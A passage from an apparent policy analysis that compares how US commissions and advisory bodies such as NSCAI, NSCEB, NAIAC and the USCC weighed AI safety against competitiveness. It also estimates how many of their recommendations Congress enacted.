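NSCEB gave more room to known catastrophic misuse than NSCAI or the USCC gave to catastrophic risk. NSCEB's safety recommendation has a budget of $1.04 billion over five years, about 7% of the total and the fourth-largest item in its funding table. In its executive summary, NSCAI asked for research on AI security but didn't name a sum. NSCEB also proposed licensing and enforceable screening, while NSCAI's safety advice applied mostly to the government's own AI.

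The history of bioweapons probably explains only part of this difference. The United States already had rules for dangerous pathogens and half a dozen agencies to apply them, so NSCEB could propose merging and improving them. NSCAI had nothing similar to work with in 2021. On the newer problem of AI models that help design organisms, NSCEB was almost as vague as NSCAI had been about alignment.

### What NAIAC meant by safety

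NAIAC had a broader idea of safety than any of the other bodies. It first met in May 2022 with 26 members. In its first-year report, it told the president that the country should lead the world in "trustworthy, inclusive, and responsible AI" and supported wider use of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks (NAIAC, 2023). Under this approach, a hiring system that discriminates has failed even if the software works as its developers intended, so NAIAC's concerns went beyond reliability, misuse, escalation and alignment.

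NAIAC turned to future dangers in October 2023 with *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which ranges from biased decisions to effects on jobs, privacy, civil liberties and global security. The same month, its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, to catalog AI incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend solutions. NAIAC borrowed the idea from cybersecurity but wanted the team to handle only risks unique to AI. The team would have filled part of the gap in the Solarium Commission's approach, because it could learn from accidents as well as attacks.

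Also in October, NAIAC issued *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement on the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public warning about extinction that May. The committee answered that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's existing risks or crowd out its opportunities, but took no position on whether the danger was real.

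This looks like a compromise between the civil society members, who had reason to want the sentence about existing risks, and the companies, which had reason to want the one about opportunities. NAIAC's papers mostly present agreed positions, so outsiders have to infer the disagreements behind them. A working group on "rights-respecting AI" also wrote its own paper on how to apply NIST's framework (listed in NAIAC 2025). Presumably some members thought the framework needed more attention to civil rights than the full committee had given it.

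Addressing one kind of risk doesn't always distract from the other, though the worry is reasonable, since officials have limited time and faulty AI had already harmed some people. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it also addressed discrimination. The next month, NAIAC published a statement supporting the order, which was probably its clearest endorsement of rules for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. NAIAC also published a recommendation titled "Generative AI Away from the Frontier" (listed in NAIAC, 2025), so it did not want frontier models to get all the attention.

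NAIAC supported safety institutes from the start. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, in November 2023. A month later, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) called for American leadership in the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The committee wanted this science to cover both the performance of models and their effects on society, especially on marginalized communities. In March 2024 it heard from two expert panels and concluded in *AI Safety* (2024) that AI safety includes both technical failures and "sociotechnical concerns", meaning problems that arise from how people and institutions use a technology.

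This definition is defensible, and engineers in fields such as aviation think about safety in much the same way. But it gives a small institute no order of priority. Testing whether a model would help a terrorist requires different experts from testing whether it treats loan applicants fairly, and an institute that can't afford both has to choose between them.

By May 2024 the committee had produced 18 sets of recommendations and held more than 70 expert interviews across 26 public sessions (NAIAC, 2024), whereas NSCAI's meetings were closed. But most of the committee's advice went to President Biden, who left office in January 2025.

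On January 28, 2025, NAIAC voted for a draft report to the new Trump administration. The report covers ten areas of AI policy and five broader priorities, with competitiveness and innovation first, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). It still includes safety testing, in a form that might appeal to the new administration. MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* describes a proposed framework for evaluating AI models that would build on FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. A framework like FedRAMP would cover models the government buys but not those that companies release only to the public.

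The members wrote that they looked forward to meeting the administration to discuss this. NAIAC does not appear to have published any advice since.

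## Evidence from counting safety against competitiveness

NSCAI's final report is split evenly between defending the country and winning the technology competition, but much of the half on defense is about adopting AI faster, so the split is a poor guide to how much the commission cared about safety. A better ratio requires counting something smaller, such as words, chapters, dollars or recommendations. The result depends heavily on which is counted, and the quickest counts are the least trustworthy.

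### Counting words

A word count is easy to do and replicate, but the words that matter in AI safety also have ordinary meanings. The USCC's *Recommendations*, a page on the commission's website, lists all 32 recommendations from 2024. Six contain the word "safety", but none of the six is about AI. Four concern imported goods, including a proposal to let the Consumer Product Safety Commission order a recall when a Chinese seller ignores its questions. Another is about the transponders that ships use to broadcast their position, and the last is about the commercial space industry.

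Adding more technical terms to the search doesn't help. The commission asked for an investigation into "the reliability of safety testing certifications" for consumer products and medical devices. Forms of "align" appear in three recommendations. The commission wanted to align limits on American investment abroad with export controls, and to align trade policies with those of friendly countries. A search for "safety", "reliability" and "align" would find nine of the 32 recommendations, none of which mentions AI. It would miss the proposal for a crash program to build AGI, which matters more for AI safety than anything else on the list.

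Even the wording of a single recommendation can vary. The AGI proposal contains the odd word "usurp", which is replaced by "surpass" in the executive summary of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024).

A word count can also miss safety advice. The executive summary of NSCAI's final report never uses the word "safety" and uses "China" seven times, but it includes a proposal on nuclear launches that is among the commission's clearest pieces of safety advice. One of the seven mentions of China is in that proposal. The summary also uses the word "aligning" once, about "U.S. strengths".

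### Counting chapters and money

Counting chapters works better than counting words, because the person counting has to decide what each chapter is about. Three of the 16 chapters in NSCAI's final report (19%) are mainly about risk or responsible use: chapter 4 on autonomous weapons, chapter 7 on reliability and chapter 8 on privacy and civil rights. Adding the chapter on threats from enemies who use AI raises the share to 25%. Defending against a rival's AI could reasonably count either as safety or as part of the rivalry.

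Chapter titles are a poor measure of how much attention a commission gave to AI safety. None of the ten chapters in the USCC's 2024 report had AI in its title, and one was called "Unsafe and Unregulated Chinese Consumer Goods". A count by title would put a tenth of the chapters under safety and none under AI, even though the commission proposed the AGI program in the chapter on emerging technologies. Hearing titles are no more helpful. One of the six hearings that year had "Safety" in its title, and it was also about consumer products.

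In 2026, by contrast, one of the ten chapters the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists has AI in its title. Relying on chapter titles alone would date the start of the commission's attention to AI two years too late.

Dollar amounts have the advantage of using the same unit in every report. The only one in NSCAI's executive summary is the $32 billion a year it wanted for AI research by 2026, so safety's share of the priced requests is zero. This is misleading because many safety measures are cheap. A public promise about nuclear launches costs almost nothing and a chip factory costs billions of dollars, whichever one people consider more important. Some of the research money could also have gone toward making AI more reliable.

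Counting dollars doesn't work for the AGI program because the USCC proposed no budget for it, so what may be the most expensive idea in any of these reports would count as zero. NSCEB's figures are more useful because its funding table had a separate line for its main safety proposal, about 7% of the total. But that share only measures what the proposal would cost, not how much difference it would make.

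### A rule for coding recommendations

Sorting recommendations by their main aim takes more judgment than the other measures but avoids their worst mistakes. The classifications below are this report's, not the commissions', and another reader could reasonably classify several items differently. A full study would have at least two people classify the recommendations separately and report how often they agreed.

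The rule has two steps, the first of which counts an item as about AI if at least one action it requests involves AI, AI chips or machines that the text describes as autonomous. A mention of AI in the reasons for a recommendation is not enough. For example, the USCC's 2025 recommendation on quantum computing mentions AI in its reasoning and cites the national AI research institutes as a model, but it doesn't count because all the actions it requests are about quantum technology.

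Each item about AI then receives one code for its main aim, which is the aim stated in the text or, if there is none, the aim that most of the requested actions serve. An item is about competitiveness if it would keep the United States ahead through money, talent, chips, faster adoption or limits on rivals. Reliability, misuse, escalation, and alignment or loss of control have the same meanings as before. Rights means privacy, civil liberties and fair treatment, and anything left over is "other".

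NSCAI's executive summary is the easiest list to work through in full. It has 15 headings where the report has 16 chapters, because one heading, on future warfare, covers both the Pentagon's digital foundations and its readiness to fight with AI. All 15 are about AI, and 11 are about competitiveness:

- Three of these are in the half on defense. They cover preparing for future warfare, using AI throughout intelligence work, and hiring more technologists.
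- The other eight make up the whole of the half on winning. They cover White House strategy, the competition for talent, research, intellectual property, chip manufacturing, protection of American technology, international alliances, and related technologies such as quantum computing.

The remaining four headings each have a different code. The heading on AI-enabled threats goes under misuse because it concerns disinformation and cyberattacks. The heading on autonomous weapons goes under escalation because the commission proposed all three of its numbered actions to reduce the risk of an unintended conflict. "Establish justified confidence in AI systems" goes under reliability, although the commission wanted reliable systems partly so that people would adopt them sooner. The heading on a "democratic model" of AI goes under rights.

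The table applies the same rule to the USCC's lists.

| List | Items about AI | Competitiveness | Reliability | Misuse | Escalation | Alignment or loss of control | Rights | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, executive summary, 2021 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| USCC, 2024 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
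| USCC, 2025 | 5 of 27 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| USCC, 2026, as summarized by Radio Free Asia | at least 2 of 30 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The two items from 2024 are the AGI program and a ban or limit on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, which also covers batteries and other power grid equipment. The import proposal counts as competitiveness because it limits a rival. But the commission also cited national security, and a coder who thought the commission was mainly worried about sabotage could classify the proposal as misuse. With only two items, this would cut the competitiveness share from 100% to 50%.

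For 2025 the denominator is 27 rather than 28, because the commission put its eighth recommendation in a classified annex. The public heading shows only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. The five items about AI cover AI chips, a factory for drones, a task force on autonomous systems, government financing for critical technologies, and the use of AI to find weaknesses in the power grid. The last is the "other" in the table, because it isn't mainly about staying ahead, and the Chinese hackers it would defend against may not be using AI, so it isn't about misuse of AI either.

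The 2026 row is a minimum and covers only the recommendations on Chinese open models and on exports of AI chips. The recommendation on open models counts as misuse because the commission was concerned about data theft and cyberattacks. Someone who saw it mainly as a barrier to Chinese products would code both recommendations as competitiveness.

### What the table can support

In NSCAI's row, the most informative, competitiveness accounts for 73% of the headings. Safety in the four senses used so far (reliability, misuse, escalation and alignment) accounts for 20%, or 27% including rights. This is close to the 19% to 25% range from counting chapters, which is mildly reassuring, although the two measures describe much the same material.

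The percentages in the USCC's rows are much less informative, and even their trend is misleading. The share of its recommendations about AI rose from 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. But the AGI program was the first recommendation in 2024, while two of the five AI items in 2025 involve AI only slightly. One of those two, the financing proposal, just includes AI in a list of critical technologies alongside minerals and biotechnology, yet a count gives it as much weight as the AGI program.

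The zeros for alignment and loss of control are the most reliable result. Several items could be classified differently among competitiveness, misuse and "other", but none of the disputes over coding is about alignment. A commission with a zero may still have raised the subject. NSCAI's final report calls for research on value alignment, but this method misses it because the call is in the body of the report, outside the headings of the executive summary.

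The table also doesn't subtract for proposals that could reduce safety. In 2025 the USCC wanted the drone factory to give priority to systems that troops could have within 12 to 24 months. Later versions would improve through use, and the military would not wait "in pursuit of flawless specifications". The table counts this proposal once for competitiveness, but it might also make the drones less reliable, at least at first. If a commission proposed one new testing program and five ways to skip testing, a table like this would still count it as contributing to safety.

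### Two hard cases

The USCC's 2025 recommendation on AI chips resembled a safety proposal, though it wasn't one. The commission wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology for export-controlled chips. Under the recommendation, Chinese customers could no longer buy chips above a certain performance threshold and would have to rent access through the cloud. Cloud companies would have to verify these customers' identities and report suspicious activity. People worried about catastrophic risk have proposed similar measures, because a government can't respond to a dangerous training run that it doesn't know about.

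The recommendation's stated purpose is to help the Commerce Department "manage strategic competition with China", so it goes under competitiveness. The details support this, since the checks would apply to customers from countries of concern and the suspicious activity would be military work or espionage. An American company that trained a dangerous model in the same data center would not trigger a report. But if Congress built the system for competitiveness, it could later extend it to safety fairly easily, and no single code captures that.

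The recommendation on autonomous systems is harder to classify because the commission wanted a task force to coordinate seven sets of actions by different departments. The Defense Department would deploy autonomous systems faster, including in combat. The Commerce Department would investigate underpriced Chinese robots and tighten export controls, and the Treasury would review Chinese investment in American robotics companies. Four civilian departments would speed up approvals for products such as self-driving vehicles and medical robots.

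Those four sets of actions are about competitiveness. But the Department of Homeland Security would set mandatory cybersecurity standards, which is closer to preventing misuse, and the Labor Department would retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation. The State Department would work against Chinese robot exports and "lead allied coordination on autonomous weapons arms control". That clause is the only mention of AI arms control in the 2025 recommendations, and it takes up half of the last item in a long list.

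The whole recommendation counts as one item about competitiveness, because most of its actions serve that aim and the commission warned that the United States would otherwise "cede a strategic advantage". Coding each department's instructions separately would make the arms control proposal visible, and would give four items for competitiveness, one for misuse, one for "other" and one split between competitiveness and escalation. But smaller units aren't automatically better, because a commission could seem more interested in a subject just by splitting its advice into more bullet points.

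### The House AI Task Force

Competitiveness might dominate the commissions' advice because people from the technology industry helped write it, or because Congress asked these bodies about defense or China. The House AI Task Force of 2024 is a useful comparison because neither explanation applies to it directly. Its 24 members were all sitting representatives, 12 from each party. Its report covered subjects from health care to copyright and was published two years after ChatGPT came out, when warnings about advanced AI were already well known.

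The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for rules on advanced AI, reported in its *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in the task force's 273-page report, in a footnote. Some published accounts give the length as 253 pages, but one mention is very little in either case. Accounts usually put the number of recommendations at 89.

This word count has the weaknesses described above. A passage about AI that helps someone make a pathogen, or about a system that its operators can't shut down, would be relevant even without the word "catastrophic". The Center for AI Policy also chose the word that best fit its own concern, and it called the rest of the report's analysis "thoughtful and comprehensive". The count is good evidence that the task force did not make catastrophic risk a major theme, but it doesn't show how much attention the task force gave to reliability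 or civil rights, or how it weighed either against competitiveness.

### Testing the two explanations

The record doesn't fit well with the idea that industry members were the main cause of the imbalance. If they were, bodies with fewer of them should have given more safety advice. Current and former technology executives and investors held seven of NSCAI's 15 seats, yet four of its 15 headings are about safety or rights. The USCC's members came mostly from government, trade and China policy, and neither of its AI items in 2024 was about safety. Jacob Helberg did have ties to the industry, but the AGI program was hardly his project alone, since all 12 commissioners voted to approve the USCC's report.

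NAIAC is evidence against this explanation because it too had industry members, yet it supported a safety institute and an incident response team. The task force had no industry members and said very little about catastrophe. These cases suggest that counting industry seats is a bad way to predict what a panel will recommend. They don't show that the industry lacked influence, since companies can also testify, lobby and donate to campaigns.

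The mandate better explains the emphasis on competitiveness. NSCAI's charter was about national security and the USCC's was about China, and both commissions gave mostly advice on competitiveness. NAIAC's mandate covered more subjects and its advice was broader, at least until it wrote for the new Trump administration in 2025 and put competitiveness first. Its mandate hadn't changed by then, so the audience probably matters too.

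But the task force had no defense mandate, so that can't explain why it wrote so little about catastrophic risk. Timing can't explain it either. In 2021 NSCAI could say that AGI looked decades away, but the task force was writing more than a year after the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public warning about extinction. The emphasis on competitiveness and the neglect of catastrophic risk may therefore have different causes. Panels that work by consensus might avoid a danger that some members consider speculative, or too few members may have known the subject. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

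A handful of panels is a small sample, and Congress did not assign their members or mandates at random. The legislators who wrote NSCAI's charter around military advantage sat on some of the same committees whose leaders then chose most of its members. If those legislators were mainly worried about losing to China, that worry could have shaped the charter, the membership and the advice. Changing only the members might then make less difference than critics of the industry expect.

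## Evidence from the statute book on how many recommendations were enacted

Congress enacted about 14% of the recommendations NSCAI made in 2020, according to the best available estimate. Other commissions report much higher rates, but they count differently. The Solarium Commission's rate for 2025 is 36% or 68%, depending on whether partly finished work counts.

The 14% figure is based on NSCAI's own count. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, said lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the AI newsletter The Batch. Congress passed the bill in December 2020 and enacted it over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021.

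Calculating what share 19 represents requires the total number of recommendations NSCAI had made by then. It published three sets in 2020. The commissioners approved 35 recommendations in July, and the October set, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), contains 66. For the March set, the summary in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) groups proposals by subject without numbering them, and lists 30 to 40 separate actions, depending on how finely they are divided. There was also a classified set on foreign threats, which outsiders can't count. The interim report of November 2019 doesn't add to the total because its 27 "preliminary judgments" were not yet recommendations.

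| Recommendations included | Number | 19 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| March, July and October 2020 | 131 to 141 | about 14% |
| March and July 2020 | 65 to 75 | 25% to 29% |
| March 2020 only | 30 to 40 | at most 48% to 63% |

The first row best shows how much of NSCAI's advice had become law by January 2021. The second is arguably a fairer test of how receptive Congress was, because both chambers passed their versions of the defense bill in July 2020, and a proposal from October could be added only during the final negotiations. Even the July proposals came out in the same week as those votes.

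The claim in some accounts that most of NSCAI's first recommendations became law is false of the commission's 2020 advice as a whole. It could be true of the March set, but only if nearly all of the 19 enacted recommendations came from that set. This is plausible, since all three examples Rigler gave (testing recruits for computational thinking, money for non-defense AI research, and AI training for human resources staff) match March proposals. But three examples don't establish it, and NSCAI's total isn't broken down by set.

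Many of the recommendations didn't need a law, so a low enacted share also doesn't mean that the government ignored the rest. In October, for example, NSCAI asked the Pentagon to publish a list of research goals for companies to work on, which the department could have done without legislation.

### The "190 laws" and the laws after 2020

The Batch also reported, citing an article in Wired, that NSCAI's recommendations had gone into "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. This can't be right, because Congress enacted fewer than 190 laws in total that year. Congress numbers its laws in order, and the defense bill that President Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was the 81st law of the Congress that opened that January. About 60 bills from the previous Congress also became law in the first weeks of 2021. All 19 recommendations that Rigler counted went into a single law.

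The figure 190 is ten times the commission's own, so it may contain an extra digit, or it may originally have counted something else, such as individual proposals in the final report. Either way, it is not a sound basis for estimating NSCAI's influence.

There is no comparable count for later laws. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* reported that, after publishing its final report in March 2021, the commission planned to spend its last six months helping to carry out its recommendations, with a focus on getting proposals into the next NDAA. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* reported that Representatives James Langevin and Elise Stefanik secured nearly a dozen amendments based on the commission's advice in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal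 2022 bill. If all of those amendments survived from the committee's version into law, they would bring the total to about 30, but out of a much larger number of recommendations, because the final report had added many more.

Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 law made a much better count possible. It requires the secretary of defense to report each year on every NSCAI recommendation that concerns the department and state whether the Pentagon intends to implement it. *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act* (2022), a blog post by SparkCognition Government Systems, a company that sells AI to the military, sets out the details. The secretary must give a timeline and a plan for each recommendation the Pentagon intends to implement, and explain why it will not implement the others. The secretary can also report that the department was already carrying out a recommendation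 "through a separate line of effort", which helps distinguish recommendations that led to changes from those that described existing work. Neither the Pentagon nor SCSP, NSCAI's private successor, appears to have published a running total based on these reports.

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the largest law that anyone could plausibly credit to NSCAI. The commission had asked for about $35 billion to revive US chip manufacturing, and the act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors. But members of both parties had introduced bills for chip factory grants in June 2020, nine months before NSCAI's final report. Congress then created the grant program in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, but without the money to run it. When NSCAI asked for that money, the program was already law and the industry was already lobbying for it. The commission probably helped, but it would be a stretch to say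 that Congress passed the act because NSCAI recommended it.

### How the Solarium Commission keeps score

The Solarium Commission has the best records because Congress, in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, added an annual review of progress to its original task. The CSC 2.0 project has continued the reviews since the commission closed. The project tracks 116 recommendations, the 82 from March 2020 and 34 from later white papers.

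Each recommendation gets one of five grades. The highest, "implemented", can mean an executive order as well as a law. A recommendation is "nearing implementation" if it is partly in law or policy, or if it is in a bill or order with a clear path to approval. "On track" requires much less, only that someone is considering the idea for a bill or that there are reported signs of progress. The fourth grade is for ideas that nobody has rejected but nobody is working on. Ma defines the lowest grade, "significant barriers", as covering ideas that are not expected to move soon but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action".

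The scale has no grade for a recommendation that Congress considered and turned down. For example, the Solarium Commission recommended that the House and Senate each create a single committee on cybersecurity. Ma writes that Congress has shown "no appetite" for this, but the scale still classes the recommendation as one whose time has not yet come.

The implementation rate depends heavily on which grades are counted. In the 2023 count, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Has Progress Made Been in Federal Cybersecurity* reproduces, 42 of the 116 recommendations were fully implemented, or 36%. Including the 36 that were nearing implementation raises the share to 67%, and adding the 26 that were on track raises it to 90%.

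Officials tend to cite the larger numbers. In 2021 the government had fully implemented 22% of the original 82 recommendations, but commission officials put the figure at 75%, according to Government Technology's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Reports on Recent Progress*. Their figure included measures that were close to enactment or only on track. CSC 2.0 (2023) gave a headline figure of "nearly 70 percent", which combined the top two grades. The table gives the full series for the original 82, from Ma.

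| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Limited progress | Significant barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13% | 44% | 16% | 5% |
| 2022 | 30% | 28% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 2023 | 40% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 1% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% | 12% | 7% | 1% |
| 2025 | 35% | 34% | 17% | 11% | 2% |

The strict rate rose steadily for three years. CSC 2.0's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* called the result "a testament to the concerted efforts of the executive branch and Congress". The number of fully implemented recommendations then fell from 39 to 29 in one year.

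The score fell because the government had backed out of earlier work, not because Congress had repealed ten laws. Ma blames cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programs, along with the lack of stable leadership at several agencies. For example, Congress wrote the State Department's cyber bureau into law in 2022, but a later reorganization scattered the department's cyber experts and took away resources the bureau needed to coordinate policy. The bureau would still count as an enacted recommendation, though it might not count as one the government is carrying out.

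This makes Ma's measure more informative than a count of statutes, but also more subjective. The Solarium Commission recommended strengthening the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17%, and a House committee approved a cut of about 5%. Whoever scores the recommendation has to decide how large a cut can be before the agency no longer counts as strengthened, and the published definitions don't help.

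The 2025 figures for all 116 recommendations are also inconsistent. The text says "more than three-quarters" are implemented or nearing implementation, but the chart appears to show 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, which is 79 of 116, or 68%. The chart is the safer source because its categories add up to 116. By that count, the share implemented is 36%, the same as in 2023.

### NSCEB and the USCC

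According to the tally in NSCEB's monthly newsletter, Congress had enacted 26 provisions reflecting 25 of the commission's recommendations "either in full or in part" as of August 1, 2026 (NSCEB, 2026). Measured against the 49 recommendations in its April 2025 report, that is 51%. Because the tally includes partial enactment, it is more comparable to the Solarium Commission's looser rate than to its strict one. NSCEB doesn't say how many of the 25 were enacted in full.

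NSCEB's progress is still fast compared with the Solarium Commission's. About a year and a half after the Solarium Commission's report, only 35% of its recommendations were implemented or nearing implementation, and NSCEB passed the 50% mark in less time. However, NSCEB had a head start, because the fiscal 2025 NDAA, passed in December 2024, already contained measures based on proposals it had made that May (*National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions*, 2024). If the 25 include any of those early proposals that didn't reappear in the main report, 49 is too small a denominator and the true share is below 51%.

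NSCEB's newsletter also gives a more favorable figure, the 40 recommendations (82%) that have seen "bipartisan legislative action" in either chamber. This can include a bill that never gets a vote, which is how most bills fail, so the figure is better evidence of interest in the recommendations than of their enactment.

Provisions that pass can be modest. NSCEB's August 2026 newsletter lists key biotechnology provisions in the committee versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. One would have a Pentagon official give a briefing on the status of a shelf-stable blood program. If it becomes law, a tally of enacted recommendations could count it the same as a provision creating a new agency.

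No comparable figure is in circulation for the USCC. It made 90 recommendations from 2024 to 2026, and the last 30 are only a few weeks old. A fair count would also be difficult for any standing commission, because it can repeat an idea for years until Congress acts. The result would depend on whether an idea recommended five times and enacted once is counted as a success rate of 100% or 20%.

### Who deserves the credit

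Commissions often recommend things that are already under way, so even a perfect list of matching laws would overstate their influence. In March 2020, NSCAI recommended that Congress double non-defense spending on AI research to $2 billion. The commission noted that the president's budget, released a month earlier, called for doubling the same research by 2022. NSCAI wanted the money sooner, but it would be hard to say how much of any later increase was due to its recommendation.

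That month it also recommended that a three-star officer continue to lead the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so the Pentagon could follow the recommendation without changing anything.

More than one commission can take credit for the same decision. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had created a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to NSCAI's concerns. The Solarium Commission had also recommended a cyber bureau there, and in 2019, before either commission had made a recommendation, the department had told Congress about its own plan for one. Adding up the commissions' tallies would count this bureau twice, and arguably neither commission should get full credit for it.

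In 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated cloud laboratories and linked it to the Genesis Mission, President Trump's program for AI in science. NSCEB reported the news with a reminder that it had recommended such a network in April 2025. NSCEB's claim to influence is stronger than most, because its recommendation came first and is quite specific. But the announcement alone doesn't show whether anyone at the foundation was acting on the recommendation.

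The sponsors of a bill can provide better evidence. Stefanik said in March 2021 that she and Langevin had worked to put many of NSCAI's recommendations into the previous year's NDAA and would do the same with the final report, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*. This is very direct attribution, but the two had also led the effort to create NSCAI. They already wanted the Pentagon to do more with AI, and might have pushed for some of the same measures without a commission.

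The roles of adviser and legislator overlap even more at NSCEB. On April 9, 2025, one day after the commission published its report, its four members from Congress introduced a bill to carry out some of its main recommendations, according to National Law Review's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act Would Implement Recommendations*. These members did not need persuading, so the commission may have contributed by getting four legislators from both parties to agree on a text, rather than by changing Congress's mind.

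Researchers could settle part of this by comparing laws with the commissions' drafts. NSCAI attached draft legislative language to its March and October sets of recommendations, and in 2026 NSCEB began publishing drafts of bills not yet introduced. A close match would establish where a law's wording came from, but Congress might have passed a similar law in different words without the draft.

The groups that produce these counts have an interest in the result. NSCAI's figure of 19 came from its own spokesperson, NSCEB's staff produce its tally, and CSC 2.0 promotes the recommendations it grades. The House's Future of Defense Task Force, a panel of legislators, also reviewed its own record. Its *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) found that the government had fully or nearly implemented 14 of the task force's 55 recommendations (25%) and had started or partly implemented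 34 more, bringing the total to 87%. The task force described this as "significant progress".

Self-scoring doesn't always inflate the numbers. A project urging Congress to do more also has a reason to report bad news, and Ma published a steep fall. But a scorecard from an outside researcher who used the same definitions for every commission would be far more useful than another from the commissions themselves. NSCEB closes on December 31, 2026, and its tally may stop then.

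### Unfunded laws and easy recommendations

The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to set up a Biotechnology Management Office, but McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the law provides no new funding, so the office has to rely on existing research funds.

Congress can provide far less money than a law authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion. A commission that had recommended more money for the foundation could still truthfully call its advice enacted. This is a particular problem for NSCAI, because so much of its advice was about spending.

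The recommendations that pass first also tend to be the easy ones. NSCAI's October 2020 set includes separate recommendations to support the Navy's community college, the Air Force's digital university and an Air Force program for learning programming languages. These programs already existed and had few opponents. A simple tally counts each of these recommendations the same as one for a new national strategy on chips.

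Several of the Solarium Commission's proposals had stalled by 2023, including a national law on notifying people about data breaches, a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, a five-year term for the director of CISA, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Similarly, Congress had enacted 25 of NSCEB's recommendations at least in part by August 2026, but the commission was still arguing for a National Biotechnology Coordination Office to coordinate federal work on biotechnology.

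The national cyber director is an exception. The fiscal 2021 NDAA created the position, one of the Solarium Commission's most ambitious ideas, within a year of the commission's report. However, Ma finds that the office can review agencies' cyber budgets but can't make the agencies spend the money differently.

Difficult recommendations usually give someone a reason to resist. A single cybersecurity committee would take power from the chairs of existing committees, and a breach law would impose duties on companies in every state. A requirement to test commercial AI models before release would have both problems. A commission could therefore have a high enactment rate even if Congress enacted none of its most demanding safety recommendations.

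## What became of the safety recommendations in law

Congress has passed laws that at least partly match five of the eight main safety recommendations from NSCAI and NSCEB. Federal agencies have acted on parts of the other three without legislation. Only one of the laws refers to a commission's safety advice by name. Congress does not appear to have acted on NSCAI's call for research on value alignment.

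The table lists the closest statute for each recommendation. "Resemblance" means the advice and the government's action have similar aims but no other clear connection.

| Recommendation | Closest statute | Section | Carried out by late 2026? | Link to a commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI officials in national security agencies | None across agencies | – | Partly, through White House guidance on chief AI officers | Resemblance |
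| Testing and evaluation policy in the Pentagon | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | 1533 | Not yet; framework due June 2027 | Resemblance |
| Standards and metrics from NIST | National AI Initiative Act, in the fiscal 2021 NDAA | 5301 | Largely; framework published January 2023 | Resemblance; the bill came before the advice |
| Assessments of risk to privacy and civil liberties | Advancing American AI Act, in the fiscal 2023 NDAA | 7224 | Partly, mostly in civilian agencies | The statute cites NSCAI's guide |
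| Human control of nuclear launch | Fiscal 2025 NDAA | 1638 | Yes, as a statement of policy | Sponsors of a related bill cited NSCAI |
| Talks with rivals on escalation | None | – | Partly, with China | Resemblance |
| Research on robustness, interpretability and value alignment | National AI Initiative Act | 5301 | Partly; nothing on value alignment | Resemblance |
| Gene synthesis screening | None that covers all companies | – | Partly, for federally funded research | Resemblance; federal work began before NSCEB's report |

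NSCAI included draft legislative language in an appendix to its final report, so researchers could look for laws that copied it. Copied wording would be stronger evidence than anything in the last column.

### NIST and the National AI Initiative Act

Congress ordered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the National AI Initiative Act, two months before NSCAI asked NIST, in its final report of March 2021, for standards, metrics and tools for judging AI models. The framework therefore did not result from that request, though it looks like the commission's biggest success on safety.

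Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced the act in March 2020. Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz had already proposed work on AI standards at NIST in a May 2019 bill, when NSCAI had barely started. NSCAI's interim report came out early enough to have helped the House bill, but the simpler explanation is that the committee overseeing NIST wanted NIST to do this work.

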